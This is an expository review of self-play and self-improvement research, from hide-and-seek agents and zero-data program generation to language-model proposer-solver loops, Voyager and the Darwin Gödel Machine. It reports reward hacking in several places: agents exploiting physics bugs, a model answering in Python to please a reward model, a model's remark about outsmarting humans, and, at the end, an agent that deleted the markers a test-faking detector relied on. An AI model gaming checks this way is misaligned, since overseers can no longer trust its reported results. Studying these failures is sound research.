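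A simulated physical world leaves more for an agent to discover than chess, where people fix in advance what each piece can do. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned a reward when the seekers couldn't see any of them, and the seekers earned a reward when they could see at least one hider. Agents could lock objects in place so that the other team couldn't move them. Nothing in the reward encouraged them to use the objects.

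The seekers first learned to chase the hiders, who then learned to build shelters from the boxes. The seekers learned to use a ramp to climb over the walls, and the hiders began locking the ramps before they hid. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could push itself along while holding the box it stood on, which the designers hadn't anticipated. Finally, the hiders learned to lock all the boxes as well as the ramps.

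Agents found other flaws in the physics engine. Some hiders pushed ramps out through the walls of the playing area, and some seekers launched themselves into the air by running a ramp into a wall at a certain angle. These discoveries were clearly novel to a human observer, and easy to understand afterward.

The researchers reported no further strategy after the hiders had locked everything. We might expect this from a game with a single purpose and few kinds of objects, since the last defense left the seekers with nothing useful to move. More training might have produced another stage, but the experiment gives no evidence of one. Some of what the agents had learned did carry over to other tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster than untrained agents in three of five tests of memory and object handling.

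### Conjectures from axioms

Mathematics has no such final defense. In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) gave an agent only the axioms of a subject and had it propose and prove conjectures. They ran it separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and," "or" and "not"), arithmetic and group theory. A transformer with random starting weights suggested conjectures and guided the search for proofs, and a proof checker verified them.

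An untrained agent fails to prove most of its conjectures, so it gets little useful feedback. But a failed search still proves other statements along the way, and the agent can learn from those proofs. If it sets out to prove A but proves B instead, it can train on the steps as though B had been its goal.

The agent also learned to propose conjectures that it could prove only with difficulty. As it improved, these became easy, and it had to propose new ones. The researchers measured the difficulty of each round's results by how low a probability an early version of the agent assigned to their proofs. By this measure, the results became harder over successive rounds, which is close to what the novelty condition requires for a frozen observer.

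The agent also got better at proving human-written theorems that it had never trained on. This suggests that the conjectures taught it something people care about. However, the experiment ran for only a few rounds, and its results were elementary. The agent didn't build up a list of lemmas as Schaul's imagined mathematician does, so it had to start each proof from the axioms.

### Learning to predict the world without seeing it

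These agents mostly learned about the one game or subject they practiced. Hughes and colleagues point out that this kind of self-play can't by itself produce science that combines insights from different fields. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether self-play could teach something more general.

The researchers trained two small transformers from random weights. The *generator* writes programs, which run on a simple simulated computer. The *learner* tries to predict each program's output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time. They then tested the learner on text, images, sound and other natural data that neither network had trained on.

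The programs use eight basic instructions, which move along a memory tape, change a value by one, repeat steps, or read and print bytes. With unlimited time and memory, this language could express any computation. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. One generated program sets a value to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, giving 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on.

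In each round, the generator writes new programs, and the system adds repeats of old programs and small variations on earlier successful ones. The learner takes one training step on the outputs of all these programs. The generator then takes a training step that makes high-reward programs more likely.

### Rewarding progress instead of difficulty

The reward has to pick out useful programs without any outside feedback. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs whose output the learner found hard to predict. They rejected this because mixing in random bytes can make a program's output arbitrarily hard to predict, so the generator would learn to produce noise, as in the noisy television problem. They don't report how this reward performed.

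Their reward instead measures whether an output would teach the learner more of what it has recently been able to learn. For a program with output y at round e, the reward is

r = |⟨∇L(y; θₑ), Pₑ ⊙ (θ₍ₑ/₂₎ − θₑ)⟩|,

where θₑ is the list of the learner's weights now, and θ₍ₑ/₂₎ is the same list from halfway through training so far. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the learner's loss on y would change as each weight increased. Pₑ scales each weight's movement by the step size that the training algorithm currently uses for it (⊙ means multiplying entry by entry). The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

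Suppose the learner has only two weights and we ignore the scaling. Since the halfway point, the first weight has risen by 3 and the second hasn't changed, so the difference is (−3, 0). An output the learner has mastered has a gradient near (0, 0), so its reward is close to 0. Random bytes might have a gradient of (0, 5), which involves only the second weight, so their reward is 0. An output with a gradient of (−2, 1) has a reward of 6, because raising the first weight further would make it easier to predict.

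Looking back over half the run gives slow learning time to show up. Changes from random bytes should tend to cancel out over that time, while changes that many programs benefit from should add up. The vertical bars make the reward positive even if the learner's recent changes have made an output *harder* to predict. A program can therefore earn a high reward by bringing back something the learner has begun to forget.

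Cowsik and colleagues chose this reward after trying several others at small scale. The following table shows the loss on web text, in bits per byte, for learners with a million weights. Lower is better, and giving every byte the same probability would give a loss of 8.

| How the generator chose programs | Loss on text |
|---|---|
| Full reward | 5.34 |
| Full reward without the vertical bars | 5.06 |
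| Same rewards, shuffled among the programs | 5.96 |
| Weight changes from the latest step only | 6.39 |
| Actual drop in loss after training | 7.40 |
| No generator, uniformly random programs | 7.75 |
| Full reward with its sign reversed | 10.62 |

Rewarding the actual drop in loss, the most literal measure of learning progress, did little better than random programs, though the average includes some runs that failed badly. The version without vertical bars did better on text but worse on most of the other data, so the bars seem to matter less than the long look back.

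A loss of 5.34 is still poor, since knowing only how often each character occurs in English would give roughly 4.5 bits. These are the smallest models in the study, but their loss illustrates that a model can improve at predicting text well before it knows any words.

### Why a universal language wasn't enough

In another comparison, the learner trained on programs from a fixed distribution. The distribution drew instructions at random, so it favored short programs, but it could still produce any program in the same language. As computation increased, the learner improved much more slowly than with self-play.

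One reason is that interesting programs are rare. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million random programs and looked for five kinds of number sequence in their outputs. They found arithmetic sequences, such as the odd numbers, but no geometric, Fibonacci, quadratic or cubic ones. At 1,024 programs a round, the expected wait for any one of those four kinds would be more than 53,000 rounds. Programs from self-play had produced geometric sequences by round 256 and the other three by round 512. (All the sequences wrap around after 255, because a byte can't hold a larger number.)

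They also tested whether the generator kept improving. For each of several points in training, they collected programs from 16 versions of the generator up to that point and trained a new learner on the programs' outputs. The later the collection ended, the higher its estimated epiplexity and the better the new learner predicted text, images and sound. The later programs therefore added structure that the earlier ones lacked.

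The learner could also pick up some new tasks from examples without any change to its weights. Given enough examples, it was nearly 100% accurate at reversing strings, recalling which items had been paired, and following a stack (a list where the last item added is the first removed). When adding two numbers, it first guessed common bytes, then copied earlier ones. It could work out the lower half of the sum's binary digits after about four examples, and the upper half after eight. Learners trained on the fixed program distribution showed little sign of this ability.

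### How well did the learning transfer?

To see how the learner improved with more computation, Cowsik and colleagues fitted the curve

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

separately for each kind of data. L is the learner's loss after C units of computation, and E is the *loss floor*, which the curve approaches but never reaches. The exponent α determines how quickly the gap above the floor shrinks. The last column of the table gives exponents that other researchers have found for models trained directly on similar data.

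| Data | Self-play exponent | Reduction in gap with ten times the computation | Exponent with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 25% | 0.048–0.099 |
| Images, two byte orders | 0.066 and 0.145 | 14% and 28% | 0.065–0.10 |
| Sound, 16-bit and 8-bit | 0.141 and 0.260 | 28% and 45% | 0.12–0.14 |
| Melodies | 0.249 | 44% | None found |
| Formal proofs | 0.129 | 26% | 0.17 |
| C programs | 0.116 | 23% | 0.17 |
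| DNA | 0.435 | 63% | 0.01–0.06 |

A regular curve is remarkable, given that the learner never trained on any of this data. But similar exponents don't mean similar performance, because each curve has its own floor. Cowsik and colleagues expect self-play to leave a higher floor than direct training, since it can't supply contingent information about the world. A learner could therefore approach its floor quickly and still predict English badly. The floors are also estimates, extrapolated far beyond the tested range.

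The exponents also depend heavily on how the researchers encoded the data. The same images gave 0.066 with one byte order and 0.145 with another. The DNA data contain only eight of the 256 possible bytes, for the four bases in upper and lower case. A learner can cut its loss from 8 bits to 3 by identifying those eight, without learning anything about genes. The million-weight learner reached 2.29 bits. Long stretches of human DNA in this format stay in one case, so guessing equally among the four bases of the current case would give a loss of only a little over 2 bits. The high exponent for DNA probably reflects the learner recognizing a small alphabet more than it reflects biology.

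For comparison, the researchers trained learners on hand-designed data from random grammars, which produce nested patterns like those in language. These learners did better than self-play on text and computer code, but worse on images, music and sound. Someone who knows what the data will be like can therefore still choose better practice material, but self-play seems to cover a wider range.

Self-play also gave ordinary training a useful start. A network with 24.4 million weights needed 320 million tokens of natural sound to finish learning when it began with self-play, compared with 496 million when it began with random weights. For images, it needed 421 million tokens instead of 588 million. The difference in loss had narrowed considerably by the end, so most of the benefit was in speed. The comparison doesn't count the computation spent on self-play.

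### What still came from outside

The networks never trained on natural data, but the researchers used it to choose the learning rate, batch size and other settings, keeping the values that gave the lowest average loss on web text and DNA. This selection can pass on only a little information about either kind of data, but an outside observer's measurements still helped decide which closed system to run.

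The designers also added ten shorthand instructions for operations that human programmers often use, such as clearing a value or copying it to its neighbors. Preliminary experiments suggested that these made self-play more efficient. The fixed program distribution had the same instructions, so they don't explain its slower progress, but they did bring some human experience into the language.

Programs could also read random bytes from an input tape, so one program could produce many different outputs. Schaul's definition of a closed system strictly doesn't allow this input, but that hardly matters here because a pseudorandom generator inside the system could supply the bytes instead.

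The experiments were also small. All the networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and each run used at most about 34 billion tokens. Cowsik and colleagues think larger systems may need a more expressive language that lets the generator build reusable tools.

### How long did the discoveries continue?

Loss on natural data measures transfer, so even a perfect fit to the curve wouldn't show that self-play is open-ended. The learner's loss on English could approach its minimum while the generator kept producing new kinds of program, or it could keep falling as the learner learned from old programs, even after the generator had begun to repeat itself. To test for open-endedness directly, researchers would need to check whether the programs' outputs meet the novelty and learnability conditions, using saved versions of the learner as the observer. Cowsik and colleagues' epiplexity test shows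 only that a fresh learner learns more from a collection that includes later programs.

The other experiments also provide little evidence about long time horizons. The hide-and-seek agents stopped finding new strategies once the hiders could lock everything. The agent that worked from axioms ran too briefly to show whether its conjectures would level off. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study of Go in which the quality of human moves rose by about two percentage points, then leveled off less than two years after a free program became available. People may have learned most of what they could from such programs, even if the programs were still improving.

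## Do language models keep improving on tasks they set themselves?

Language models can improve by practicing on tasks they write themselves, but in experiments so far most of the gain comes early, and improvement then slows, stops or reverses. Unlike AlphaZero or the hide-and-seek agents, these models start with what they retained from human writing, so they have much more to practice with.

### How the loop works

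In the usual loop, a *proposer* writes a task and a *solver* attempts it several times. A check or a vote decides which answers earn a reward, and training then updates both roles. Often a single model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built the tasks from short Python programs. Each task has a program, an input and an output. For example, the program might double a number and add 1, so an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

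- In *deduction*, it sees the program and the 3, and predicts the 7.
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the 7, and looks for an input that produces it.
- In *induction*, it sees several inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes a program that also works on pairs it hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, one round goes as follows:

1. The proposer reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a program and input that differ from them.
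2. Python runs the program twice. The system keeps the task only if the program finishes without an error, gives the same output both times and avoids certain risky software packages.
3. The solver attempts the task several times, and Python checks the answers.
4. Training makes the proposals and answers that earned more reward more likely.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. If s is the share of its attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

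r = 1 − s when 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 otherwise.

A task that the solver gets right one time in four therefore earns the proposer 0.75. A task that it always or never gets right earns nothing, because the solver can't learn from it.

A model can set itself tasks it can't yet solve because making and checking a task is often much easier than solving it. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering the primes from their product can take an impractically long time. Abduction has the same form, since the proposer picks an input, Python computes the output, and the solver has to work backward. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this gap in difficulty allows a weaker proposer to train a stronger solver.

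However, the gap has to suit the solver. If a program encrypts its input, the output looks like noise to the solver, which learns nothing from trying to reverse it. Other kinds of work have little gap to exploit, and Liu and colleagues give correcting grammar as an example.

### How much the models gained

Other loops use different rewards. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained the proposer and solver as two separate models. It had no interpreter to supply the correct answers, so it used the solver's most common answer to each question. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used one model to write instructions and follow them. A separate reward model, trained by other developers to imitate human preferences, scored the responses, and the proposer received a higher reward when the solver's score was low.

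In the following table, the number before "B" is the size of the model in billions of weights.

| Experiment | Starting model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Average of coding and math | 35.0 to 40.7 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Same | 40.2 to 50.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Same | 40.1 to 53.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Same | 16.0 to 19.2 |
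| *R-Zero* | Qwen3 4B | Math | Up 6.49 points |
| *R-Zero* | Qwen3 4B | General reasoning | Up 7.54 points |
| *R-Zero*, after three rounds | Qwen3 8B | General reasoning | Up 3.81 points |
| Kuba and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | Share of wins against the starting model | About 33% to 40.6% |

The 7B coding model in Zhao's experiment gained 15.2 points in math, although it had practiced only on code. Its final average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on questions selected by people. But the 7B model that isn't specialized for coding rose from 39.8 to 46.8, and its developer's instruction-trained version scores 46.7. Training on self-set tasks therefore improved that model about as much as ordinary further training did.

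The 40.6% win rate reported by Kuba and colleagues is an improvement because many comparisons end in a tie, and the starting model wins only a third of the time against itself. Training on Alpaca, an existing set of instructions, gave almost the same win rate, 40.9%, and adding self-play after that training raised it to 43.1%. The gain was much larger on one set of conversational questions, from 28.7% to 46.3%, but performance fell on another set that resembles ordinary chatbot requests.

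After 200 training steps, Zhao's 7B and 14B models were still improving on tasks like those they had practiced, while the 3B model had leveled off. Liu and colleagues report that *R-Zero* peaks early and then declines. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models that repeatedly trained on answers they had labeled themselves. A 1.5B math model's score rose from 37.1 to 40.3 by the third round, and a 7B model's rose from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds brought little gain or made the models worse.

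All these models are much smaller than the leading ones. Zhao's larger models gained more, so a leading model might gain more from a loop than these models did, but the experiments don't show how long it would keep improving.

### Training on one's own output

A loop can fail through *model collapse*, in which models get worse as each trains on text from the one before. *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Han, Zhang and Yang, 2026) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues that found this decline.

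Suppose a word makes up one in 1,000 words of a language, and a model trains on a sample of 1,000 words. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing, a model that only copies the frequencies in its sample will never produce it, and neither will any later model that trains only on that model's output. Rare words and ideas are the most likely to disappear, so the text becomes less varied over time.

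Developers can keep a word from disappearing over successive model generations by training every generation on a sample of the original text that contains it. A closed system can keep the original text too, but this only preserves what the model already had.

These loops also differ from plain copying because a check or score favors some outputs over others. Many penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version, which is like the pull toward a base distribution that Avestimehr and colleagues recommend. Kuba and colleagues found this penalty important for keeping the proposer from writing meaningless instructions.

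### When the solver agrees with itself

A solver that learns from a vote can become more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose it answers a question 16 times, giving 12 nine times, the correct answer, 15, five times, and other numbers twice. If each answer's reward is the share of answers that match it, 12 gets 9/16 and 15 gets only 5/16, so training makes 12 more common. Eventually all 16 answers are 12, and each gets the highest possible reward. This kind of training compares the answers with one another, so once they are all the same, it stops changing the model.

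If the solver had favored 15 at the start, the same process would have made it more accurate. A vote therefore helps on questions where the model's most common answer is right and hurts where it is wrong. Han and colleagues cite similar evidence that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback often fail to remove errors and sometimes make the answers worse.

### Filtering tasks or improving the reward

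Many researchers have tried to stabilize these loops with better rewards. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, argue that it matters more which tasks get into training. They trained a Qwen3 4B model to predict the output of Python programs and varied three parts of the loop:

- With the filter on, a task entered training only if its program ran and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, any task in a readable format could enter.
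- The solver's reward depended either on the true output or on agreement among its 16 answers.
- The proposer's reward depended on how often the solver failed, judged either by the true output or by the output that the proposer itself had claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small language with 15 operations on whole numbers. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one answer, and the model had not seen the language before.

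| Filter | Proposer's reward based on | Solver's reward based on | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Own claim | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Own claim | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
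| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Own claim | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, every model learned with the filter and collapsed without it. The true output didn't help the solver once the training tasks included many programs whose output can change from one run to the next, such as programs that print a set, whose order can vary.

Pu and colleagues' conclusion that no reward is enough without the filter is too strong for the small language, where the solvers whose reward depended on the true output stayed near their starting accuracy. They explain that the language itself rules out ambiguous outputs, as the filter does elsewhere. A loop therefore needs some guarantee that its tasks have definite answers, whether from a filter or from the environment. The gains in the small language are also uncertain, because they are only seven to ten points and each score,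 based on 150 questions, has a standard error of about four percentage points.

Pu and colleagues also report that a proposer with access to the truth can speed up collapse, as it did in Python without the filter when the solver's reward depended on agreement. They suggest that such a proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's answers converge more easily, so it reaches a wrong consensus in fewer steps. But both versions ended with almost no correct answers, and in the small language the proposer with the truth led to better final accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The experiments show that giving the proposer the truth won't protect a solver that learns only from agreement, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm.

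### How much leakage a loop can tolerate

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected Python tasks through the filter, with agreement as the solver's reward. With a 5% leak, accuracy on new tasks fell only from 0.674 to 0.668, but on the training tasks the gap between the solver's agreement and its actual accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new tasks was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but 0.004 with a 40% leak, so someone tracking only test accuracy would have had little warning of the drop. Even with the 40% leak, the score on a broader set of tests stayed slightly above its starting value.

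In another run, the filter was strict for 150 steps and then had a 5% leak. By step 450, accuracy was 0.420, compared with 0.674 for a filter that stayed strict. Pu and colleagues take this as evidence against loosening the filter later in training. However, a 5% leak from the start did almost no damage, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

There is a formal result about imperfect checking, which Pu and colleagues cite from Rad and co-authors. It uses Youden's index,

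J = (share of valid items accepted) − (share of invalid items accepted).

J is the share of correct answers a checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, so a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has J = 0.6. The theorem shows that a model trained on a fixed set of tasks begins to learn the wrong thing once J falls below zero. Pu's loop collapsed even though its filter still had J = 0.6 with a 40% leak. Pu and colleagues explain that in self-play, bad tasks also influence which tasks the proposer writes next.

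This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the theorem is about a checker that sometimes misjudges answers. Pu's index describes a filter for tasks, and their solver's reward didn't depend at all on whether its answers were correct. The theorem therefore doesn't give a general limit on how far a model can train itself.

### When the tasks stop teaching

A strict filter on proposed tasks can keep training stable, but the model may still stop improving. In Pu's experiment with the filter and true outputs, the model learned quickly for about 160 steps while the proposer contributed new tasks. It then improved more slowly by reusing old tasks, and stopped improving at about step 440. In the run with the strict filter and an agreement reward, less than 1% of the proposer's late output qualified for training. Pu and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of new tasks at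 the right difficulty. Loosening the filter didn't relieve the shortage.

The reward can also encourage poor tasks. In *Absolute Zero*, the proposer gets a reward of 0 for a valid but trivial task and −1 for a task that fails the checks. Suppose an ambitious program has an even chance of failing the checks and would earn 0.4 if it passed. Its average reward is −0.3, so the proposer would get a higher reward for a trivial task. This may help explain why Liu and colleagues found that the proposer tended toward programs that simply return their input.

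A deterministic program can also be impossible to learn from. Suppose a program scrambles its input so thoroughly that its output is effectively a random number from 0 to 7. The program returns the same output every time Python runs it on that input, so the task passes the filter. The solver will guess correctly about once in eight attempts, so the proposer can receive a reward of about 7/8. This is the noisy television problem with pseudorandom output instead of true noise.

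Zhao's results suggest that varying the tasks matters more than training the proposer. The ordinary 7B model's final score fell by 1.4 points when the proposer wasn't trained, and by 3 points when the proposer no longer saw examples of its earlier tasks, which had helped it write different ones.

Liu and colleagues measured whether the tasks contained more to learn as training continued. They ran Zhao's loop for nine rounds with a 3B model and estimated the epiplexity (the amount of structure a limited observer can extract) of each round's tasks. On abduction tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.94, but epiplexity was about 49,000 bits in both the first and last rounds. In some of the rounds between them, it reached 162,000 to 183,000 bits.

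Liu and colleagues see these jumps as a sign of instability, but the estimates for each kind of task fall into two fairly narrow bands. For induction, they are all either about 76,000 bits or between 459,000 and 474,000. The method trains a model on the tasks several times and uses the estimate from whichever pass gives the shortest total description. A small change in the tasks could therefore change which pass is used and shift the estimate greatly, so the structure in the tasks may have hardly changed. On either interpretation, the rising rewards didn't come with a steady increase in what there was to learn.

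In a separate test, Liu and colleagues trained solvers from 0.5B to 14B parameters on tasks written by three other models. As the solvers got larger, the estimated structure rose and then fell. The researchers suggest that the largest solvers memorized the tasks instead of learning their patterns. A larger pretrained model may also have learned more of those patterns already, leaving less to learn from the tasks. Liu and colleagues recommend increasing the model's size or thinking time as its tasks become richer, and also having it look for outside information.

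### Adding a library

SPICE, a 2025 system that Liu and colleagues discuss, gives the proposer a collection of documents. The proposer can read a passage and write a question whose answer is in it, and the solver has to answer without seeing the passage. The documents provide correct answers in subjects where no program can check the solver's answers.

A fixed collection of documents keeps the system closed in Schaul's sense, but the model can exhaust it. Liu and colleagues argue that a loop using such a collection eventually amounts to ordinary training on those documents. *Dr. Zero* (2026) instead lets the model use a search tool. It reports that loops without outside data often do poorly on general knowledge questions, and that its search agents match or outperform strong agents trained on human-selected questions. If the tool searched the live web, the system would no longer be closed.

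Even a little human text can greatly change which tasks a model writes. Yu and colleagues had models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12.0 kinds and GPT-5.5 produced 11.1. When the prompts drew on a whole set of 175 human-written examples, the figure was 29.1, compared with 20.0 for the examples themselves. Methods that expanded on individual examples stayed closer to 20. These figures measure only variety, so they don't show that a model would learn more from the more varied requests.

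### New abilities or greater reliability?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at what it could already do. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts before training and 90% afterward. Before training, it already had an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts, so training mostly made it more reliable. If it had failed in a million attempts before training, the case for a new ability would be much stronger. Zhao's scores come from one answer per question, so they can't show which of these happened.

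Pu's results suggest that much of the gain is greater reliability. With the filter on, a reward for correct answers raised accuracy in Python from 0.14 to 0.71, and a reward for agreement alone raised it to 0.67, more than 90% of that gain. Agreement doesn't indicate which answer is right, so rewarding it mostly strengthens answers the model already favors. Liu and colleagues also cite studies in which models seemed to improve by recalling material from pretraining rather than by reasoning better. One of these studies attributes the improvement to test questions that were already in the pretraining data.

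The loop's reward also favors reliability, since a solver gets no useful signal from a task it never solves. But the solver may still gain new abilities if practice on problems it sometimes gets right lets it occasionally solve slightly harder ones and learn from those. The agents in Poesia's and Cowsik's experiments started with random weights, so they must have gained new abilities from their own tasks.

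The strongest evidence for new abilities in Zhao's experiment is the improvement in math. Models trained on human-selected coding tasks gained only 0.65 points in math on average, while the two 7B models that set their own tasks gained 10.9 and 15.2. But this could also mean that self-set tasks were better at bringing out math skills the models had already learned in pretraining. Llama's much smaller gain suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. Overall, the results suggest that training on self-set tasks has so far mainly made models more reliable, but they don't show that it can do nothing more.

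### Where feedback and coverage fall short

Schaul's feedback condition is easiest to meet in programming, where Python can check an answer exactly. But Python checks only the answer, not the reasoning behind it. Zhao's Llama model once wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans." The reward did not discourage such a statement if the final answer was correct. Zhao and colleagues say that such self-improving systems still need human oversight.

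Feedback is much less reliable for ordinary conversation. With one reward model, Kuba's solver learned to answer most requests in Python, whether or not that helped. The researchers got better results by having the starting model rate the quality of each exchange, and say training could then continue "effectively, indefinitely." This means only that the loop no longer degenerated into nonsense, not that the model would keep improving.

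Their published examples also contain a factual error that the loop had no reliable way to correct. After 1,000 training steps, the proposer generated a task that called for a submarine that could dive to 100 meters. The solver's answer put the pressure at that depth at about 1,000 times the pressure at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times.

Yu and colleagues tested nine models as judges on 150 examples chosen to expose common biases, such as a preference for longer answers or a more confident tone. Without a list of criteria, the models' average accuracy ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.5 for guessing between two answers. With criteria, it rose to between 0.64 and 0.84. A solver could still learn to exploit the remaining errors.

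Schaul's coverage condition is also hard to meet, because designers tend to choose tasks that are easy to check. In a survey, Yu and colleagues found that studies of self-play in language models concentrate on subjects such as math and programming. *LongZero* (2026) extends self-play to reasoning over long texts and cites other work on games and agents. Zhao's filter excludes programs with random outputs, although many real situations involve chance. Kuba and colleagues accept that their method is limited by the judgment of its reward model and by what people know about the physical world, unless AI systems can collect their own evidence.

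## Do reasoning, memory and self-made tools keep producing novelty?

A language model with frozen weights can still build on its own notes, programs and proofs, because they become part of its next input. Such agents have produced new results in programming and mathematics, where their work is reliably checked. Without a goal or any check on their work, they tend to settle into a few themes, sometimes within dozens of steps.

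### Thinking longer and keeping notes

In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With a method called Tree of Thoughts, a language model writes down several possible next steps, judges which look promising, and backtracks when one fails. Han and colleagues report that this raised the success rate from 4% to 74%. The model already knew arithmetic, so searching longer found answers it would otherwise have missed. But it saved nothing it could use on later puzzles, so solving one left it no better prepared for the next.

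Reflexion, another method in the survey, does keep information between attempts. After a failed attempt, the agent writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. An agent using Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in a test of short programming tasks.

Notes help an agent only if it uses them. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites Ríos-García and co-authors' evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a refuted belief in only 26% of cases. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and critics) accounted for 1.5%.

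Bisht and colleagues conclude that critics and ranking can only reorder ideas the model has already produced. This is true of a critic that picks the best of ten ideas, but an agent that writes and keeps a useful program changes what it can try next.

### Voyager's library of skills

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues built such an agent for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools and buildings. GPT-4 made the decisions, and its weights never changed. Voyager stored what it learned in a library of short programs that GPT-4 had written.

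GPT-4 uses the character's location and inventory to propose a task a little beyond what it has done before, such as making a stone pickaxe. It writes a program for the task, and the game runs it. If the program fails, GPT-4 reads the error messages and reports from the game, such as that a material is missing, and revises the program. GPT-4 then judges, in a separate prompt, whether the task is complete. If it is, Voyager stores the program with a description of what it does. For each later task, Voyager retrieves the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, and the new program can call them.

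A program that smelts iron can call one that builds a furnace, which can call one that mines stone. This reuse greatly shortens the search for new programs.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the best competing agent. Without its skill library, its progress leveled off in the later part of the run. The choice of tasks mattered even more than the library, since replacing Voyager's chosen tasks with random ones cut the number of items by 93%.

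Much of that knowledge probably came from people, because GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of internet text, and the internet has many Minecraft guides explaining that wood leads to stone, stone to iron and iron to diamonds. The game also has a fixed list of items, so a longer run would eventually have run out of new ones. Voyager shows that a library can extend a run of discoveries, but 160 rounds are too few to show how far.

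Han and colleagues argue that loops like this are reliable only when coupled to signals from outside the *model*. In Voyager, those signals come from the game, which can be part of the same closed system as the model.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

Voyager added skills but couldn't change how it acquired them. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let a coding agent edit its own scaffold. The name refers to Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on a benchmark instead.

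The first agent was a frozen language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system also keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have had few offspring.
2. A language model reads the record of the parent's failures on the benchmark and proposes a change.
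3. The parent edits its own code to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts the benchmark. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source software that agents have to fix. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes also raised scores when the researchers swapped in other language models, so the gains didn't come only from working around one model's quirks.

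The archive lets the search build on earlier agents as well as the latest successful one. Some ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that always built on the most recent agent, and another in which the original agent made every modification. Both ended with lower scores than the full system.

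A rise of 30 points with a frozen model can be consistent with the finding that scaffolds explain only 1.5% of the variation in success, because that figure depends on which scaffolds are compared. The first agent's scaffold was about as bare as a scaffold can be. The changes were modest. The agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, and to write several repairs and choose among them. Human engineers had built similar features into other coding agents, so an expert observer would find these discoveries more useful than novel.

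The benchmark supplied most of what Schaul's feedback condition requires. People had reported the faults and written the tests that decide whether a repair works. A closed system could contain these tasks from the start, so using them doesn't break closure. But the agent couldn't add tasks or judge whether the existing ones still measured anything worth improving, and its score couldn't rise above 100%.

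The agents also found ways to raise a score without doing what it was meant to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tests. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the detection program looked for.

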